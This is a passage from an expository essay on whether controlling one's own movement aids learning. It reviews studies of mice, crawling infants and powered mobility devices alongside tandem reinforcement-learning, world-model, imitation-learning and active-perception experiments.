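To explain his results, Held drew on an idea that Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt had put forward in 1950. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, they proposed, it also keeps a copy of the command and uses it to predict what the senses should report next. Any difference between the prediction and the actual report is a prediction error. For a running mouse, a simple version is

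$$e = g\,r - v,$$

where $r$ is the running speed, $v$ is the speed at which the scene flows past, and $g$ is the learned ratio between them. Suppose $g$ is 1 and the mouse runs at 10 centimetres a second past a wall. It expects a flow of 10, sees 10, and the error is zero. If the view freezes in mid-run, the error jumps to 10. An animal with such a signal can distinguish the motion it causes from motion that comes from elsewhere, such as a cat.

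If mice learn the ratio between running and visual flow by running and watching, then a mouse that grows up where the two are unrelated should have no expectation that a frozen view would violate. Attinger (2017), in *Visuomotor coupling shapes a sensorimotor circuit in mouse Cortex*, tested this in virtual reality. For some young mice, running moved the picture normally. For others, the picture's motion was unrelated to their running. Both groups could run and both saw moving pictures, so this is a cleaner comparison than the carousel, where only one kitten walked.

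In normal mice, some neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, respond strongly when the view stops matching the animal's movement. In Widmer and colleagues' summary of the finding, these mismatch responses were absent in mice raised without this coupling of movement and vision, and appeared only after the animals first experienced it. *Coupling of movement and vision* (Medical Xpress, 2017) describes a circuit in which inhibitory neurons that produce the hormone somatostatin interact with excitatory neurons to compute the difference between the visual flow expected from the mouse's running speed and the flow it actually sees.

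The change could still have originated elsewhere in the brain and only shown up in the visual cortex. To test this, Widmer and colleagues disabled NMDA receptors, which neurons use to change their connections with experience, only in the visual cortex. Normal visuomotor integration and skill learning required these receptors, which suggests that learning occurs in the visual cortex itself.

A mouse can already move its eyes, head and body when its eyes open, so it begins to see and begins to change what it sees at the same time. *Functional correlates of immediate early gene expression in mouse visual cortex* reports an experiment in which Keller's group separated the two. They kept 16 mice in complete darkness for 40 days, then introduced vision first and normal coupling between movement and vision later, recording from the cortex every 12 hours for six days. Each step was accompanied by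 its own changes in how the neurons responded, so seeing contributes something before the animal has any control over what it sees.

Running also arouses a mouse, and *Action and learning shape the activity of neuronal circuits* (Pakan, Francioni and Rochefort, 2018) reports that arousal and locomotion both alter activity in this part of the brain. Arousal alone probably doesn't explain the missing responses, since mice in both of Attinger's groups ran. But mice with the random picture may have learned to ignore it, so a difference in attention could still explain them. These measurements of neurons show that a particular error signal depends on coupling, but they don't show that an uncoupled mouse can't perceive the world.

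### Optic flow and the fear of heights

Many infants begin to crawl on hands and knees at about eight months, and around then they also begin to use their eyes differently. When a person moves forward, the scene straight ahead expands from the point they are heading for, and the scene at the sides slides backwards in roughly parallel lines. James Gibson, a psychologist of perception, emphasised that this pattern, called optic flow, carries information about one's own movement. It can also mislead, so a passenger in a stationary train may feel that it is moving when the train on the next track pulls out.

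Researchers measure the effect with a moving room, a small enclosure whose walls slide while the floor stays still. The illusion of movement is strong enough to make a standing 13-month-old fall over. *Do Balance Demands Induce Shifts in Visual Proprioception in Crawling Infants?* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2019) tested 49 infants aged eight to nine months; 19 could not crawl, 15 crawled on their bellies and 15 on their hands and knees. Each infant sat strapped into a seat on a force plate while polka-dotted walls slid 35.5 centimetres in two seconds. The researchers calculated how closely the infant's sway followed the walls.

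When the whole room moved, all three groups scored about 0.55, so all could sway in response to what they saw. When only the side walls and ceiling moved, the hands-and-knees crawlers still scored 0.55, but the non-crawlers scored 0.39 and the belly crawlers 0.41. The groups differed in how they used optic flow at the edges of their vision.

The belly crawlers had been moving themselves about for nearly five weeks on average, not significantly less than the hands-and-knees crawlers, yet they resembled infants who couldn't crawl at all. Evidently, controlling one's own movement is not enough. Anderson, He and colleagues suspect that balance matters, since a baby on its belly cannot topple. They also consider that belly crawling may take so much effort that it leaves little attention for anything else.

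Peripheral flow may also be why babies become afraid of heights. According to the review by Anderson and colleagues, mothers report that new crawlers will go straight off the edge of a bed but start avoiding edges within two to four weeks. Infants can see a drop before they fear it. Experiments have tested this on a large version of the visual cliff, with tiles four feet below the clear surface on the deep side. Six-month-olds who cannot yet crawl put out their hands when someone lowers them towards the shallow side but not towards the deep side, where they land happily on their bellies. Bad falls don't explain the fear, since infants who have fallen more are hardly more cautious.

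Bennett Bertenthal and Joseph Campos proposed that infants learn through crawling to rely on peripheral flow for balance. In their account, the nearest visible surface at the edge of a drop is far away, so head movements produce very little flow, while the inner ear and muscles still signal movement as usual. The infant feels unsteady, and this unsteadiness makes the height frightening. If so, infants who sway more in the moving room should be more reluctant to cross the deep side, and Audun Dahl and colleagues found this among new crawlers.

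That result is a correlation. Babies who crawl early may differ from late crawlers in many other ways, and a baby who develops faster might both sway more and be more fearful.

### Giving infants a vehicle

Ichiro Uchiyama and colleagues (2008) avoided this problem by randomly assigning infants who could not yet crawl to two groups. One group used a powered-mobility device, a motorised seat that rolls forward when the baby pulls a joystick, and the other did not. After 15 days of training, the infants who had driven the device swayed more with the side walls of the moving room than the others did. They also showed more distress when the walls moved, as one would expect if they felt they were losing their balance. The researchers also compared infants of the same age and found similar responses in crawlers and in non-crawlers who had used a wheeled baby walker.

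Dahl and colleagues (2013) used the device to test the whole sequence from driving to fear. Infants who can't crawl can't show fear by refusing to cross a visual cliff, so the researchers lowered them towards its deep and shallow sides and measured their heart rates. Heart rate differed more between the two sides in infants who had driven the device than in those who had not. The drivers also swayed more in response to peripheral optic flow, and this greater sway fully accounted for the association between driving and the heart-rate difference.

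Because infants were randomly assigned to drive or not, these experiments are far better evidence than comparisons of early and late crawlers. They show that experience of moving about can bring on both the use of peripheral flow and signs of wariness, in babies too young to have developed them by crawling. The evidence that using peripheral flow leads to wariness is weaker. The experiments did not randomize how much infants swayed, so sway could be a marker of some other change that driving produced. In a further study, still running when the review appeared, infants crossed the deep side through a corridor with either plain walls or patterned ones, which restored peripheral flow. Preliminary data showed that infants with more than six weeks of crawling experience were more willing to cross between patterned walls, as the theory predicts.

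A baby driving the powered vehicle is seated, so it needs less balance than a baby on hands and knees, although starts and stops will jolt it. If driving works and belly crawling doesn't, effort seems to explain the difference better than balance does, because pulling a joystick leaves a baby free to look where it is going.

The comparison group in these experiments did not ride, so the drivers both controlled a vehicle and saw many more minutes of forward optic flow than the other infants. A baby riding in a second vehicle that copied the first one's movements would have separated the effects of control and flow. The review gives reasons to expect such a passenger to learn less. Carried infants may face any direction, so moving forward doesn't produce a consistent pattern of flow, and they mostly look at nothing in particular. But neither reason would apply to a passenger strapped in facing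 forwards with something interesting ahead.

### Finding hidden objects

At eight or nine months, infants who have found a toy several times at place A often keep searching there after watching someone hide it at place B. This mistake, called the A-not-B error, becomes less common at about the age when infants start to move around. Rosanne Kermoian and Joseph Campos tested infants who were all 8.5 months old. When infants had to wait three seconds before searching, 76% of those who had crawled on hands and knees or used a walker for at least nine weeks looked in the right place, compared with 13% of those who could not yet move around. Belly crawlers again did no better than infants who could not crawl.

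Infants who start crawling late also improve late at finding the toy. Campos and colleagues followed seven infants with spina bifida, a condition of the spine that delays crawling, who began to move independently at between 8.5 and 13.5 months. They found the toy on 14% of trials before they could crawl and on 64% afterwards. Unpublished data from Beijing, where infants crawled two to four months later than North American norms, showed the same pattern. Age alone can't easily explain these results, although whatever allows a late crawler to crawl might also help it search.

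Bai and Bertenthal's results make it less likely that crawlers do better because they are more mature in general. They hid an object under one of two cups in front of 33-week-old infants, then either carried the infant round to the opposite side of the table or turned the table itself. After being carried round, hands-and-knees crawlers found the object on 72% of first trials, belly crawlers on 30% and non-crawlers on 25%. When the table was turned, the groups did not differ. The advantage appeared only for the kind of change that crawlers have practised, since they often change their own position but almost never see a table rotate.

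Crawling might help babies find hidden objects in several ways. A baby who stays put can remember that the toy is "on the left", but this stops working once the baby goes round the sofa. Crawlers may also get better at watching a hiding place, and in the laboratory those who watch it find the toy more often. Or they may have learned to hold a goal in mind for as long as it takes to reach it. According to the 2013 review, no experiment had confirmed any of these mechanisms or shown that locomotion causes better search, though studies with the powered device were under way.

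In *Toward a Causal Science of Early Play?*, Serino and Ossmy (2025) likewise complain that most of the evidence on infant movement in general is still correlational. The few randomised studies they describe have found narrow effects. In one, eight-month-olds played with blocks every day for eight weeks while others looked at books. The block players got better at noticing an odd shape but not at estimating numbers. In other studies, three-month-olds wore "sticky mittens" that let them pick up toys before they could grasp. Some of these studies found that the infants later explored objects more, while others found little or no benefit.

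### Toddlers in the Explorer Mini

Powered mobility devices let children move themselves when disabilities prevent them from crawling or walking. In *Promoting agency and communication through powered mobility*, Gijbels, Ingraham and colleagues (2026) studied ten toddlers with motor disabilities, averaging 22 months old. The children drove the Explorer Mini, a commercial joystick-controlled device for one- and two-year-olds, in a room full of toys. Nine completed 12 sessions and one completed 11. Each session had two driving periods of 15 to 20 minutes, with caregivers and at least two researchers present.

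Before and after the programme, a physical therapist gave the children the Bayley Scales, a standard test of infant development. Raw scores rose in five of the seven areas, including cognition and understanding of language. Raw scores tend to rise with age, so the age-adjusted scores are more informative. On the age-adjusted scale, where 10 is typical, average cognition rose by 1.4 points from 3 and understanding of language by 0.9 from 4.9. The other five areas showed no significant age-adjusted gain. Home recordings of eight of the children contained more babbling and words after the programme, though adults spoke to them no more than before. During the sessions, sounds of delight became more common and sounds of distress less common.

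Every child in the study drove, so the gains are hard to interpret. The children might have improved as much over those weeks without the device. They took the same test twice, got used to the laboratory and had hours of play with attentive adults and toys chosen for them. Any of these could have raised their scores or improved their mood. Gijbels and colleagues acknowledge that they can't infer a cause without a control group, and that making many comparisons increases the risk of a false positive. The two age-adjusted gains had one-tailed p-values of 0.025 and 0.027, and neither would be significant after a standard correction for seven comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 0.007.

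To isolate the effect of steering, the study would need a comparison group of children who had the same room, toys, adults and rides, but with an adult working the joystick. Even a control group that stayed at home would not be enough. The caregivers had little doubt that steering mattered. One said that driving might let her child move on from "the adults take you places" to "I take me places!" The chance to move independently is a good reason to give a child the device, whether or not it improves test scores.

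### Growing up with very little movement

Many people who have never been able to move themselves are not badly impaired, which suggests that self-movement isn't necessary for normal perception and thought. Children with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy, a disease of the nerve cells that drive the muscles, can usually sit but never walk unaided, and their intelligence is generally normal. Some animals also need little practice at moving before they respond to depth. Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)* recounts that in the original visual cliff studies, chicks, lambs and young goats less than a day old froze when placed on the deep side.

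This evidence shows that crawling and walking are not indispensable. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they help, because a child can develop the same abilities more slowly or by another route. Anderson, Campos and colleagues accept this. In Dahl's experiment, some infants who had neither crawled nor driven already responded to peripheral optic flow, and they also showed more signs of wariness. A normal score on an intelligence test at school age doesn't show when a child first became wary of edges or learned to find a toy from the other side of a table.

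Children who can't crawl still act in ways that a machine trained on video can't. They choose where to look, many can use their hands, and they can get an adult to bring them things by crying, pointing or asking. Hein thought that all visually guided movement might depend on eye movements. If he was right, a child who can't crawl but can look around still has the most basic kind of control. Someone who had been unable to move even their eyes since birth would be a more decisive case, but it would be hard to find out what they perceived.

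Delays in disabled children are also difficult to use as evidence that movement matters for development. The toddlers in the Explorer Mini study were behind in language and cognition as well as movement. But several had cerebral palsy or other neurological conditions, and a brain injury can delay speech and thought directly, not just by limiting movement.

### Control, varied experience and attention

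The studies most likely to show an effect of control are those of Attinger's mice and of the kittens that saw with one eye while walking and the other while riding. The animals in both studies could see and exercise, but the conditions differed in whether their own movements changed what they saw. Even so, a mouse shown a random picture, like a passive kitten, loses information as well as control, because its movements have no visual consequences to learn.

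Crawling probably improves infants' spatial search mainly by giving them more varied experience. Crawlers had an advantage when they changed places but not when the table turned, which looks like the result of practice with particular kinds of change. Varied experience may also help explain an older finding in rats. Mark Rosenzweig and colleagues found more and larger connections between neurons in rats that explored a complex environment than in rats that could only look at it. The explorers controlled their movements, but they also touched, smelled and climbed things that the others only saw. Animals that control their movements but get little variety may even learn something too simple. In the virtual reality that Keller's group uses, a mouse moves only forwards or backwards, and the ratio of visual flow to running speed never changes. *The locus coeruleus broadcasts prediction errors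 across the cortex* suggests that mice trained there for long periods may overlearn this one relation.

Attention best explains the result for the kittens with the toy cars. It may also explain why belly crawlers gained little from moving, even though they controlled their movement. It could explain some of the original carousel result too, since a kitten that decides where to walk has a reason to look.

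Driving brings on a fear of heights in infants, but it is still unclear which part of the experience causes it. Driving gave Dahl's infants control, a great deal of forward optic flow and a reason to watch where they were going, and the comparison infants had none of these.

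## Machines trained on identical experience, with and without control

Machines allow a stricter comparison than kittens or infants do. A researcher can record everything one learning program observes, its actions and its rewards, then train a second program on the same record.

### The tandem experiment

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) made this comparison in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using programs that play Atari video games. Each program is a neural network that takes in the screen and estimates a value for every joystick action. This value, written $Q(s,a)$, is the total future reward the program can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays well afterwards, with later rewards counting slightly less. The program picks the action with the highest Q-value, except for a small share of moves that it makes at random.

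The program learns Q-values by trial. Suppose action $a$ brings a reward $r$ and leads to a new state $s'$. The program then moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The second term is itself an estimate, so the program is using one guess to improve another. Researchers call this bootstrapping. (The experiment used a variant, Double DQN, in which one copy of the network picks the best next action and an older copy supplies its value.)

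Ostrovski and colleagues trained these networks in pairs. The two networks in a pair started with different random parameters, because otherwise they would have stayed identical. The active network played the game and filled a store with its latest million moves. Both networks then learned from the same batches of stored moves, in the same order. The passive network played only in tests, and those moves were not stored. The name "tandem" comes from the bicycle, on which both riders travel the same route but only the front one steers.

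Across 57 Atari games, the passive network generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for the active network. The same happened in simpler control problems, in a set of miniature Atari games and with a more elaborate learning program. After 100 million steps, the two networks rated different actions highest in more than 75% of states on average. Their value estimates were similar for the actions the active network usually took and differed more for the others.

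Suppose, for example, that moving left is worth 10 in some state and moving right is worth 8. The active network ranks the two moves correctly and nearly always goes left. The passive network wrongly values right at 12. If it were playing, it would go right, receive less than 12 and lower its estimate. But the store contains almost no moves to the right, so its estimate stays too high until the test, when the passive network goes right every time.

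Pong was an exception where the passive network did well. Ostrovski and colleagues point out that Pong has only three actions and that in many states none of them does irreversible harm.

### Why the passive network fails

Many researchers had blamed bootstrapping for the trouble with learning from recordings. If a network overestimates the value of one action, the formula above passes the error back to the states that lead there. To test this explanation, Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive network the targets computed by the active network, so both networks adjusted their estimates towards the same numbers. The passive network stopped overestimating values relative to the active one, but it still failed to learn to play all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore makes the problem worse but is not its main cause.

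The data mattered more. When the active network made more random moves, the passive network came closer to its partner's score, presumably because the store held more examples of actions that the active network would not otherwise have chosen. Randomness in the game itself did not help. One version sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, which made the game less predictable but showed the passive network few new actions. Extra training on the same data made the passive network worse, so it was not simply undertrained.

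The most surprising result came when the passive network started out as a good player. Ostrovski and colleagues trained one network normally for part of the run, then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy learned from the original's games. The two networks had the same parameters at first, so the copy began with data from its own policy. In all but the easiest games, the copy's play soon collapsed.

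To rule out bootstrapping here too, they trained the copy only to predict the total reward that the original went on to receive, which is ordinary supervised learning. Its predictions for the recorded moves became accurate, but its play still collapsed. The original played well and seldom made a wrong move, so its games contained little evidence about wrong moves. As the copy adjusted its values for the good moves, its values for the rare ones also shifted, and a few of them ended up highest.

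This drift depends on function approximation, the use of a network with shared parameters instead of a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Updating a network's estimate for one move also shifts its estimates for moves it has hardly seen, which doesn't happen in a table. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this by letting the passive network share some of the active network's five layers and train only the rest. The more layers it shared, the better it played, and when it trained only the last layer, it matched the active network. They also varied the size of the networks, but the results are inconclusive because the main text reports that the gap between the two networks shrinks with width and grows with depth, while an appendix reports the opposite.

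Another result helps explain what the passive network was missing. When Ostrovski and colleagues trained it to reproduce the active network's values for every action in each state, not just the one taken, the gap shrank greatly and in some games closed. The passive network still had no control over the game, but it now had information about the actions that weren't taken.

### How much of its own data a learner needs

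Ostrovski and colleagues also let the passive network play and store its own moves, then mixed some of them into its training batches. With 10% to 20% of its own data, the gap became much smaller, and with an even mix it disappeared. They did not report this test across all 57 games and left a full investigation for later.

A related experiment suggests that 10% may still leave a large gap. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on the same batches from one shared store of experience, using 55 Atari games. One network played 90% of the episodes and the other played 10%, and the one that played less did significantly worse. The two results are compatible, because the gap could shrink a lot and still be large.

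A puzzling result from teams of networks prompted the experiment. Researchers often train several networks on shared data, hoping that differences in their behavior will lead them to explore more of the game. Lin and colleagues trained teams of ten, with each network producing a tenth of the shared data. They found that the individual members usually played worse than a network trained alone on the same amount of data, although combining the ten by vote often made up for the difference.

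These results show that the data have to cover the states and actions that a particular learner's policy would lead it into, as well as enough of the game overall. Two networks that share every batch see the same amount of the game, yet one still does worse. Lin and colleagues also found signs that breadth helps. Members of the ten-network team outperformed the network that had produced 10% of the data in a pair, even though the team's data came from more policies unlike their own. The researchers think the wider coverage was probably responsible but did not test this rigorously.

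### The same test with a learned world model

A world model might reduce the disadvantage of learning from another agent's experience. The rules by which a ball rolls do not depend on who pushed it, so a model trained on one agent's pushes should also work for another's. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*. They used DreamerV3, which learns a world model from its experience and then trains its policy entirely on sequences generated by that model. The 31 tasks included simulated walking, simulated robot arms and miniature Atari games.

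The study compared three agents. The active agent collected its own data over a million steps. The tandem agent received the active agent's training batches in the original order, as in the 2021 experiment. The passive agent sampled at random from the active agent's full dataset from the start, which is closer to how people train a robot on existing data. The tandem and passive agents started with different random parameters from the active agent's.

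The passive and tandem agents usually did worse than the active agent, and the tandem agent did worst. The passive agent sometimes learned faster at first, because it could learn from successful runs that the active agent had not yet achieved, and in a few tasks it needed no help. In other tasks, its score fell later in training as its model began to overfit the fixed data.

In one task, the agent had to move a ball through a maze from the top left corner to a target at the bottom right. Only the active agent learned to get there. Chen and colleagues counted how often each place along an agent's final route appeared in the stored data. The median was 650 visits for the active agent, 54.5 for the passive one and 37 for the tandem one, so the two agents without control had wandered into places that their shared data barely covered. At one point the passive agent's model produced an image of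 the ball near the target while the ball was far away in an unfamiliar part of the maze.

Chen and colleagues explain the failure as a loop. A world model always contains errors, and a policy trained inside it will find places where the model wrongly predicts a high reward. The active agent goes to such a place, finds no reward, and adds that result to its data, which corrects the model. An agent without control keeps the error. In a test, it heads for the predicted reward and reaches unfamiliar states, where its model is even less accurate. Its policy then chooses actions based on these predictions, which take it further off course. It may drift back into familiar states by luck, but in the maze this did not help, because its policy was already poor in those states.

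Errors in the tandem agent's world model and in its policy both contribute to its poorer performance, by amounts that depend on the task. Chen and colleagues gave the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every training step, so that only the policies differed. The gap between the two agents almost vanished on a hopping task but remained large on a task with a four-legged robot.

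In another test, the tandem agents started with parameters very close to the active agent's. Even a small initial difference eventually led to a large difference in performance, though this test used only one random seed. Two policies that start almost alike soon make different mistakes, and the recording contains only the active agent's.

Chen and colleagues also trained a passive agent on only the second half of the active agent's stored experience, which they treated as expert data because the active agent was mostly succeeding by then. The passive agent did even worse than one trained on a sample from the whole store. Successful runs resemble each other, so they leave most of the environment unseen. This suggests that training a world model only on demonstrations by skilled operators would work poorly, although the experts in this study were programs in simulation.

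Passive agents learned better from data collected by an agent that explores for its own sake. Chen and colleagues rewarded an agent for going where several predictors disagreed, then trained passive agents on the data it collected. The passive agents generally did better than the active agent they were paired with. However, the active agent had separate policies for exploring and for doing the task, and only the exploring policy collected data, so its task policy had no direct control either. A fairer test is the comparison with an ordinary active agent that gathered data while pursuing the task itself, which the passive agents matched on some tasks.

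On two hard tasks, running on four legs and picking up and placing an object, much of the data collected through pure exploration was of irrelevant behaviour, and the resulting agents performed much worse than ones trained on task data. Rewarding a mixture of exploration and success helped with the running task.

In a final test, the passive agent was allowed to act a little. It typically matched the active agent's performance when self-generated data equal to 10% of the original store was added at regular intervals. With 1%, its progress was unstable. An adaptive version acted only when its model did much worse on its own test runs than on the stored data. It needed an average of 5.67% across the 31 tasks, ranging from zero to about 20%.

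This 6% excludes the test runs. The agent checked itself every 5,000 steps by playing four episodes, which takes 2,000 steps in tasks with 500-step episodes. Over a million-step run, the checks would take about 400,000 steps, compared with about 57,000 steps of added data. A real robot would have to make all those movements. Chen and colleagues note that the agent could check less often, but at the frequency tested, the fixed 10% schedule would probably involve less movement in total.

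### How small errors compound in imitation

A robot that learns by imitation can drift from its demonstrator's course, which is a similar problem with older mathematics. The simplest form of imitation, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bounds. Suppose the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in situations the expert visits, and a run lasts $T$ steps. In the worst case, a single slip ruins every remaining step. There are $T$ chances to slip, each with probability $\epsilon$, and each slip costs at most $T$ steps, so the expected extra cost is at most

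$$T^2 \epsilon.$$

For an error rate of 0.01 over 50 steps, this is $2500 \times 0.01 = 25$. Now suppose instead that the policy has the same error rate in the situations that it visits itself. If an expert could recover from any slip at an extra cost of at most $u$, the bound becomes

$$u T \epsilon,$$

which is 0.5 when $u$ is 1.

The 25 is an upper bound. A policy that slips with probability 0.01 at each step, and is wrong at every step after its first slip, makes about 11 mistakes on average in 50 steps, which is still over twenty times 0.5. The smaller bound also assumes that the robot can recover from a slip. If one slip sends it down a staircase, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

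Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger to get a low error rate in the situations that the learner visits. The learner acts, an expert says what the right action would have been at each point, and the learner trains on all the answers collected so far before acting again. The learner's actions determine which situations it visits, but the expert supplies every correct action.

More recent theory reduces the gap between the two bounds under certain conditions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy heavily for giving a low probability to what the expert did. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same state, they bound how often the learner will depart from the expert at any point in a whole run, and so avoid adding up the damage step by step. With $n$ recorded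 runs, a choice among $|\Pi|$ possible policies and a total reward of at most $R$, the shortfall is of order

$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n}.$$

If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R$ equals $T$. A task ten times longer then requires about ten times as many demonstrations, compared with a hundred times as many under the older analysis. If the total reward has a fixed limit, the bound does not depend on the length of the task. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, letting the learner act and asking the expert for corrections cannot improve on this. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer runs did not make imitation worse.

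The result requires a learner that can represent the expert's policy and that uses the same parameters at every time step. Foster and colleagues suggest that acting probably does have advantages in practice, and that current theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain them.

A further difficulty for robots is that a program setting a steering angle will nearly always differ from the expert by a fraction of a degree, whereas one choosing among joystick buttons can match the expert exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, a one-millimetre deviation that grew by 20% at each step would reach about nine metres after 50 steps.

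The proof covers even systems that settle down when left alone. The learner is in one of two possible systems and doesn't have enough data to tell which. Each system has an expert whose corrections keep it steady but would make the other unstable. A learner that did nothing would be safe in both but would not be imitating either expert, and a smooth, simple policy that does imitate the expert will amplify small errors in at least one of them. The theorem applies to both behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed dataset with rewards. If the system can be unstable without an expert's corrections, no method that learns only from ordinary expert runs can avoid the problem.

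These are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues' experiment with a simulated walker shows that continuous control doesn't always produce them. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that plain behaviour cloning has limited compounding error if the expert's runs are spread widely enough around the ideal path, even though the learner never acts during training.

### Recording the mistakes in advance

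Expert demonstrations can deliberately cover a wider range of situations. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) added noise to a supervisor's commands during demonstrations. The noise pushed the robot slightly off course, so the supervisor had to steer it back, and the recording included these recoveries as well as clean runs. In simulated walking tasks, the method matched DAgger. In tests with four human supervisors, where a real robot had to push clutter aside to reach an object, it performed 62% better on average than ordinary behaviour cloning.

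Adding noise to the supervisor's actions was also easier on the machine than DAgger. Under DAgger the learner has to make its own mistakes, so it falls much more often than a supervisor with added noise. On a simulated humanoid, the noise reduced the supervisor's reward by only 5% during training, while the policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the supervisor.

Laskey and colleagues needed a partly trained policy to set the noise. They compared its proposed actions with the supervisor's, without letting it drive, and adjusted the noise to resemble its estimated errors. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simpler method can be enough. The expert performs some runs normally and others with random noise of a fixed size, and the log records the actions the expert intended,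 without the noise. If the system is smooth and the expert can recover from small pushes, this keeps errors from growing exponentially. It requires only one round of data collection, and nobody has to run the learner first.

The noise works because it enters through the same controls as the learner's errors, so it tends to push the robot in the directions in which those errors would grow. In a simulated running task, Zhang and colleagues found that training with enough noise did about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert, and in a humanoid task it was more reliable than DAgger.

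They also prove that imitation needs no extra data in some systems. If a system settles down by itself, imitation is safer when the learner predicts a short sequence of actions and carries it out before looking again. With less feedback during the run, the learner doesn't react to each small deviation with a slightly wrong correction, and the deviation has time to die out.

This evidence counts against the idea that control itself makes the difference. Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that generating at least moderate amounts of one's own experience is "for the most part *necessary*" for learning to act, and their results show that someone else's experience is often a poor substitute. But the passive network in their experiment had no control and little data on the mistakes that its own policy would make. Noisy demonstrations supply that data without giving the learner control, and they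 largely close the gap in imitation. Exploration data did the same in many of the DreamerV3 tasks. So a learner needs data that cover its own likely mistakes, and acting is one way to get such data.

Acting does have a practical advantage over the alternatives. A policy's mistakes change as it learns, and an active agent's data change with them automatically. Someone who makes a recording has to guess the mistakes beforehand, which is feasible for small deviations from a good path but harder when the policy could be wrong about any part of a maze. A recording can go out of date quickly, as it did for the copied Atari player, even though that player began with a policy identical to the one that produced the data.

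A passive network may not need to guess if its recording is very large. In 2020, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues got strong results by training Atari players offline on all 200 million moves from a full training run, which would include the mistakes of many successive policies. The tandem networks had access to only the latest million. When Ostrovski and colleagues enlarged the passive network's store, its performance deteriorated more slowly but still ended well below its partner's. They suspect that dataset size explains the difference from Agarwal's results, but they did not test a store of 200 million moves.

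Offline reinforcement learning also has methods that help a learner avoid mistakes in situations its data don't cover. Some keep the policy close to the actions in the dataset, and others assume low values for actions the data rarely show. For world models, MOPO subtracts a penalty from the imagined reward where the model's predictions are uncertain. In the maze, such a penalty could lower the value of the imagined target in the unfamiliar corner, without anyone having to go there and find it missing.

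The passive agents in the two tandem studies had no such protection. They used learning methods designed for agents that can correct themselves by acting, so part of the measured gap may reflect an unsuitable method. Ostrovski and colleagues allow for this when they conjecture that training on a fixed dataset is unstable "without strong explicit regularization or additional inductive bias", meaning built-in restraints of roughly this kind. But if the best route through the maze is missing from the recording, a policy restrained to stay close to the recorded routes is unlikely to find it.

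## Moving in order to see better

Besides helping a robot learn, movement can help it perceive the scene in front of it, as in Bajcsy's active perception. For example, a robot looking at a half-hidden cup can see more of it from a second viewpoint, but how much more depends on which viewpoint it chooses.

### A cup behind a cereal box

A robot at a kitchen table sees the rim of a white cup above a cereal box. The cup could be a mug with a handle or a beaker without one. A sharper camera wouldn't help the robot tell which, because the box hides the part of the cup where a handle would be.

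Suppose the two are equally likely. If $p$ is the probability that the cup is a mug, the robot's uncertainty in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit for $p = 0.5$, as for a coin toss. The robot can roll to the left end of the table or the right end, and from each end it can see a handle only on that side. The owner is left-handed, so four out of five mugs stand with the handle to the left.

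If the robot goes left, it sees a handle with probability 0.4, and its uncertainty falls to zero. Otherwise, the cup could still be a mug with its handle to the right. The probability of that is $0.1/0.6$, or one in six, which leaves 0.65 bits. The expected reduction in uncertainty is

$$1 - (0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 0.65) = 0.61 \text{ bits}.$$

If it goes right, it sees a handle with probability only 0.1. Otherwise the probability of a mug is still 0.44, which leaves 0.99 bits, so the expected reduction is

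$$1 - (0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 0.99) = 0.11 \text{ bits}.$$

In what roboticists call next-best-view selection, a robot scores each viewpoint it could reach by the expected reduction in uncertainty and moves to the one that scores highest.

A robot that chose between the two ends by coin toss would gain 0.36 bits on average, and one that stayed put and took more pictures would gain nothing. So 0.36 of the 0.61 bits come from having a second viewpoint, and the other 0.25 from choosing which one. If handles pointed left and right equally often, either end would provide 0.31 bits and choosing would add nothing. Choosing helps only if the robot has some idea beforehand of which view will be more informative.

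The calculation leaves out how far the robot has to move. If the left end is six metres away and the right end one metre, going right yields slightly more information per metre. The calculation also covers only one move, although a robot that visits both ends will know for certain what the cup is.

### More views or better ones

*Embodied Visual Recognition* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that allows a similar division. A simulated agent started three to six metres from a piece of furniture, with at least a fifth of it in view. The agent could take ten steps or small turns, and then had to name the object and draw its whole outline, including the hidden part, as it would appear in the first image. The test used 2,170 views in houses the agent had not seen in training.

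The researchers trained a network to combine successive images, using images from the shortest path towards each object. They then tested the same network with different ways of moving. They scored each outline by overlap, which is the area that the predicted and true outlines share, divided by the total area they cover.

| Behaviour in the test | Objects named correctly | Outline overlap |
|---|---|---|
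| Stayed still, first image repeated | 93.0% | 66.7% |
| Moved at random | 93.1% | 67.8% |
| Took the shortest path to the object | 93.2% | 68.6% |
| Chose moves with a learned policy | 93.3% | 68.8% |

For outlines, most of the gain came from choosing the moves when the baseline is a network trained only on still images. That network scored 67.6%. The new views from random movement added 0.2 points, and choosing the moves added another 1.0. The table shows a gain of 1.1 points from random movement, but its still agent used a network trained for a moving agent.

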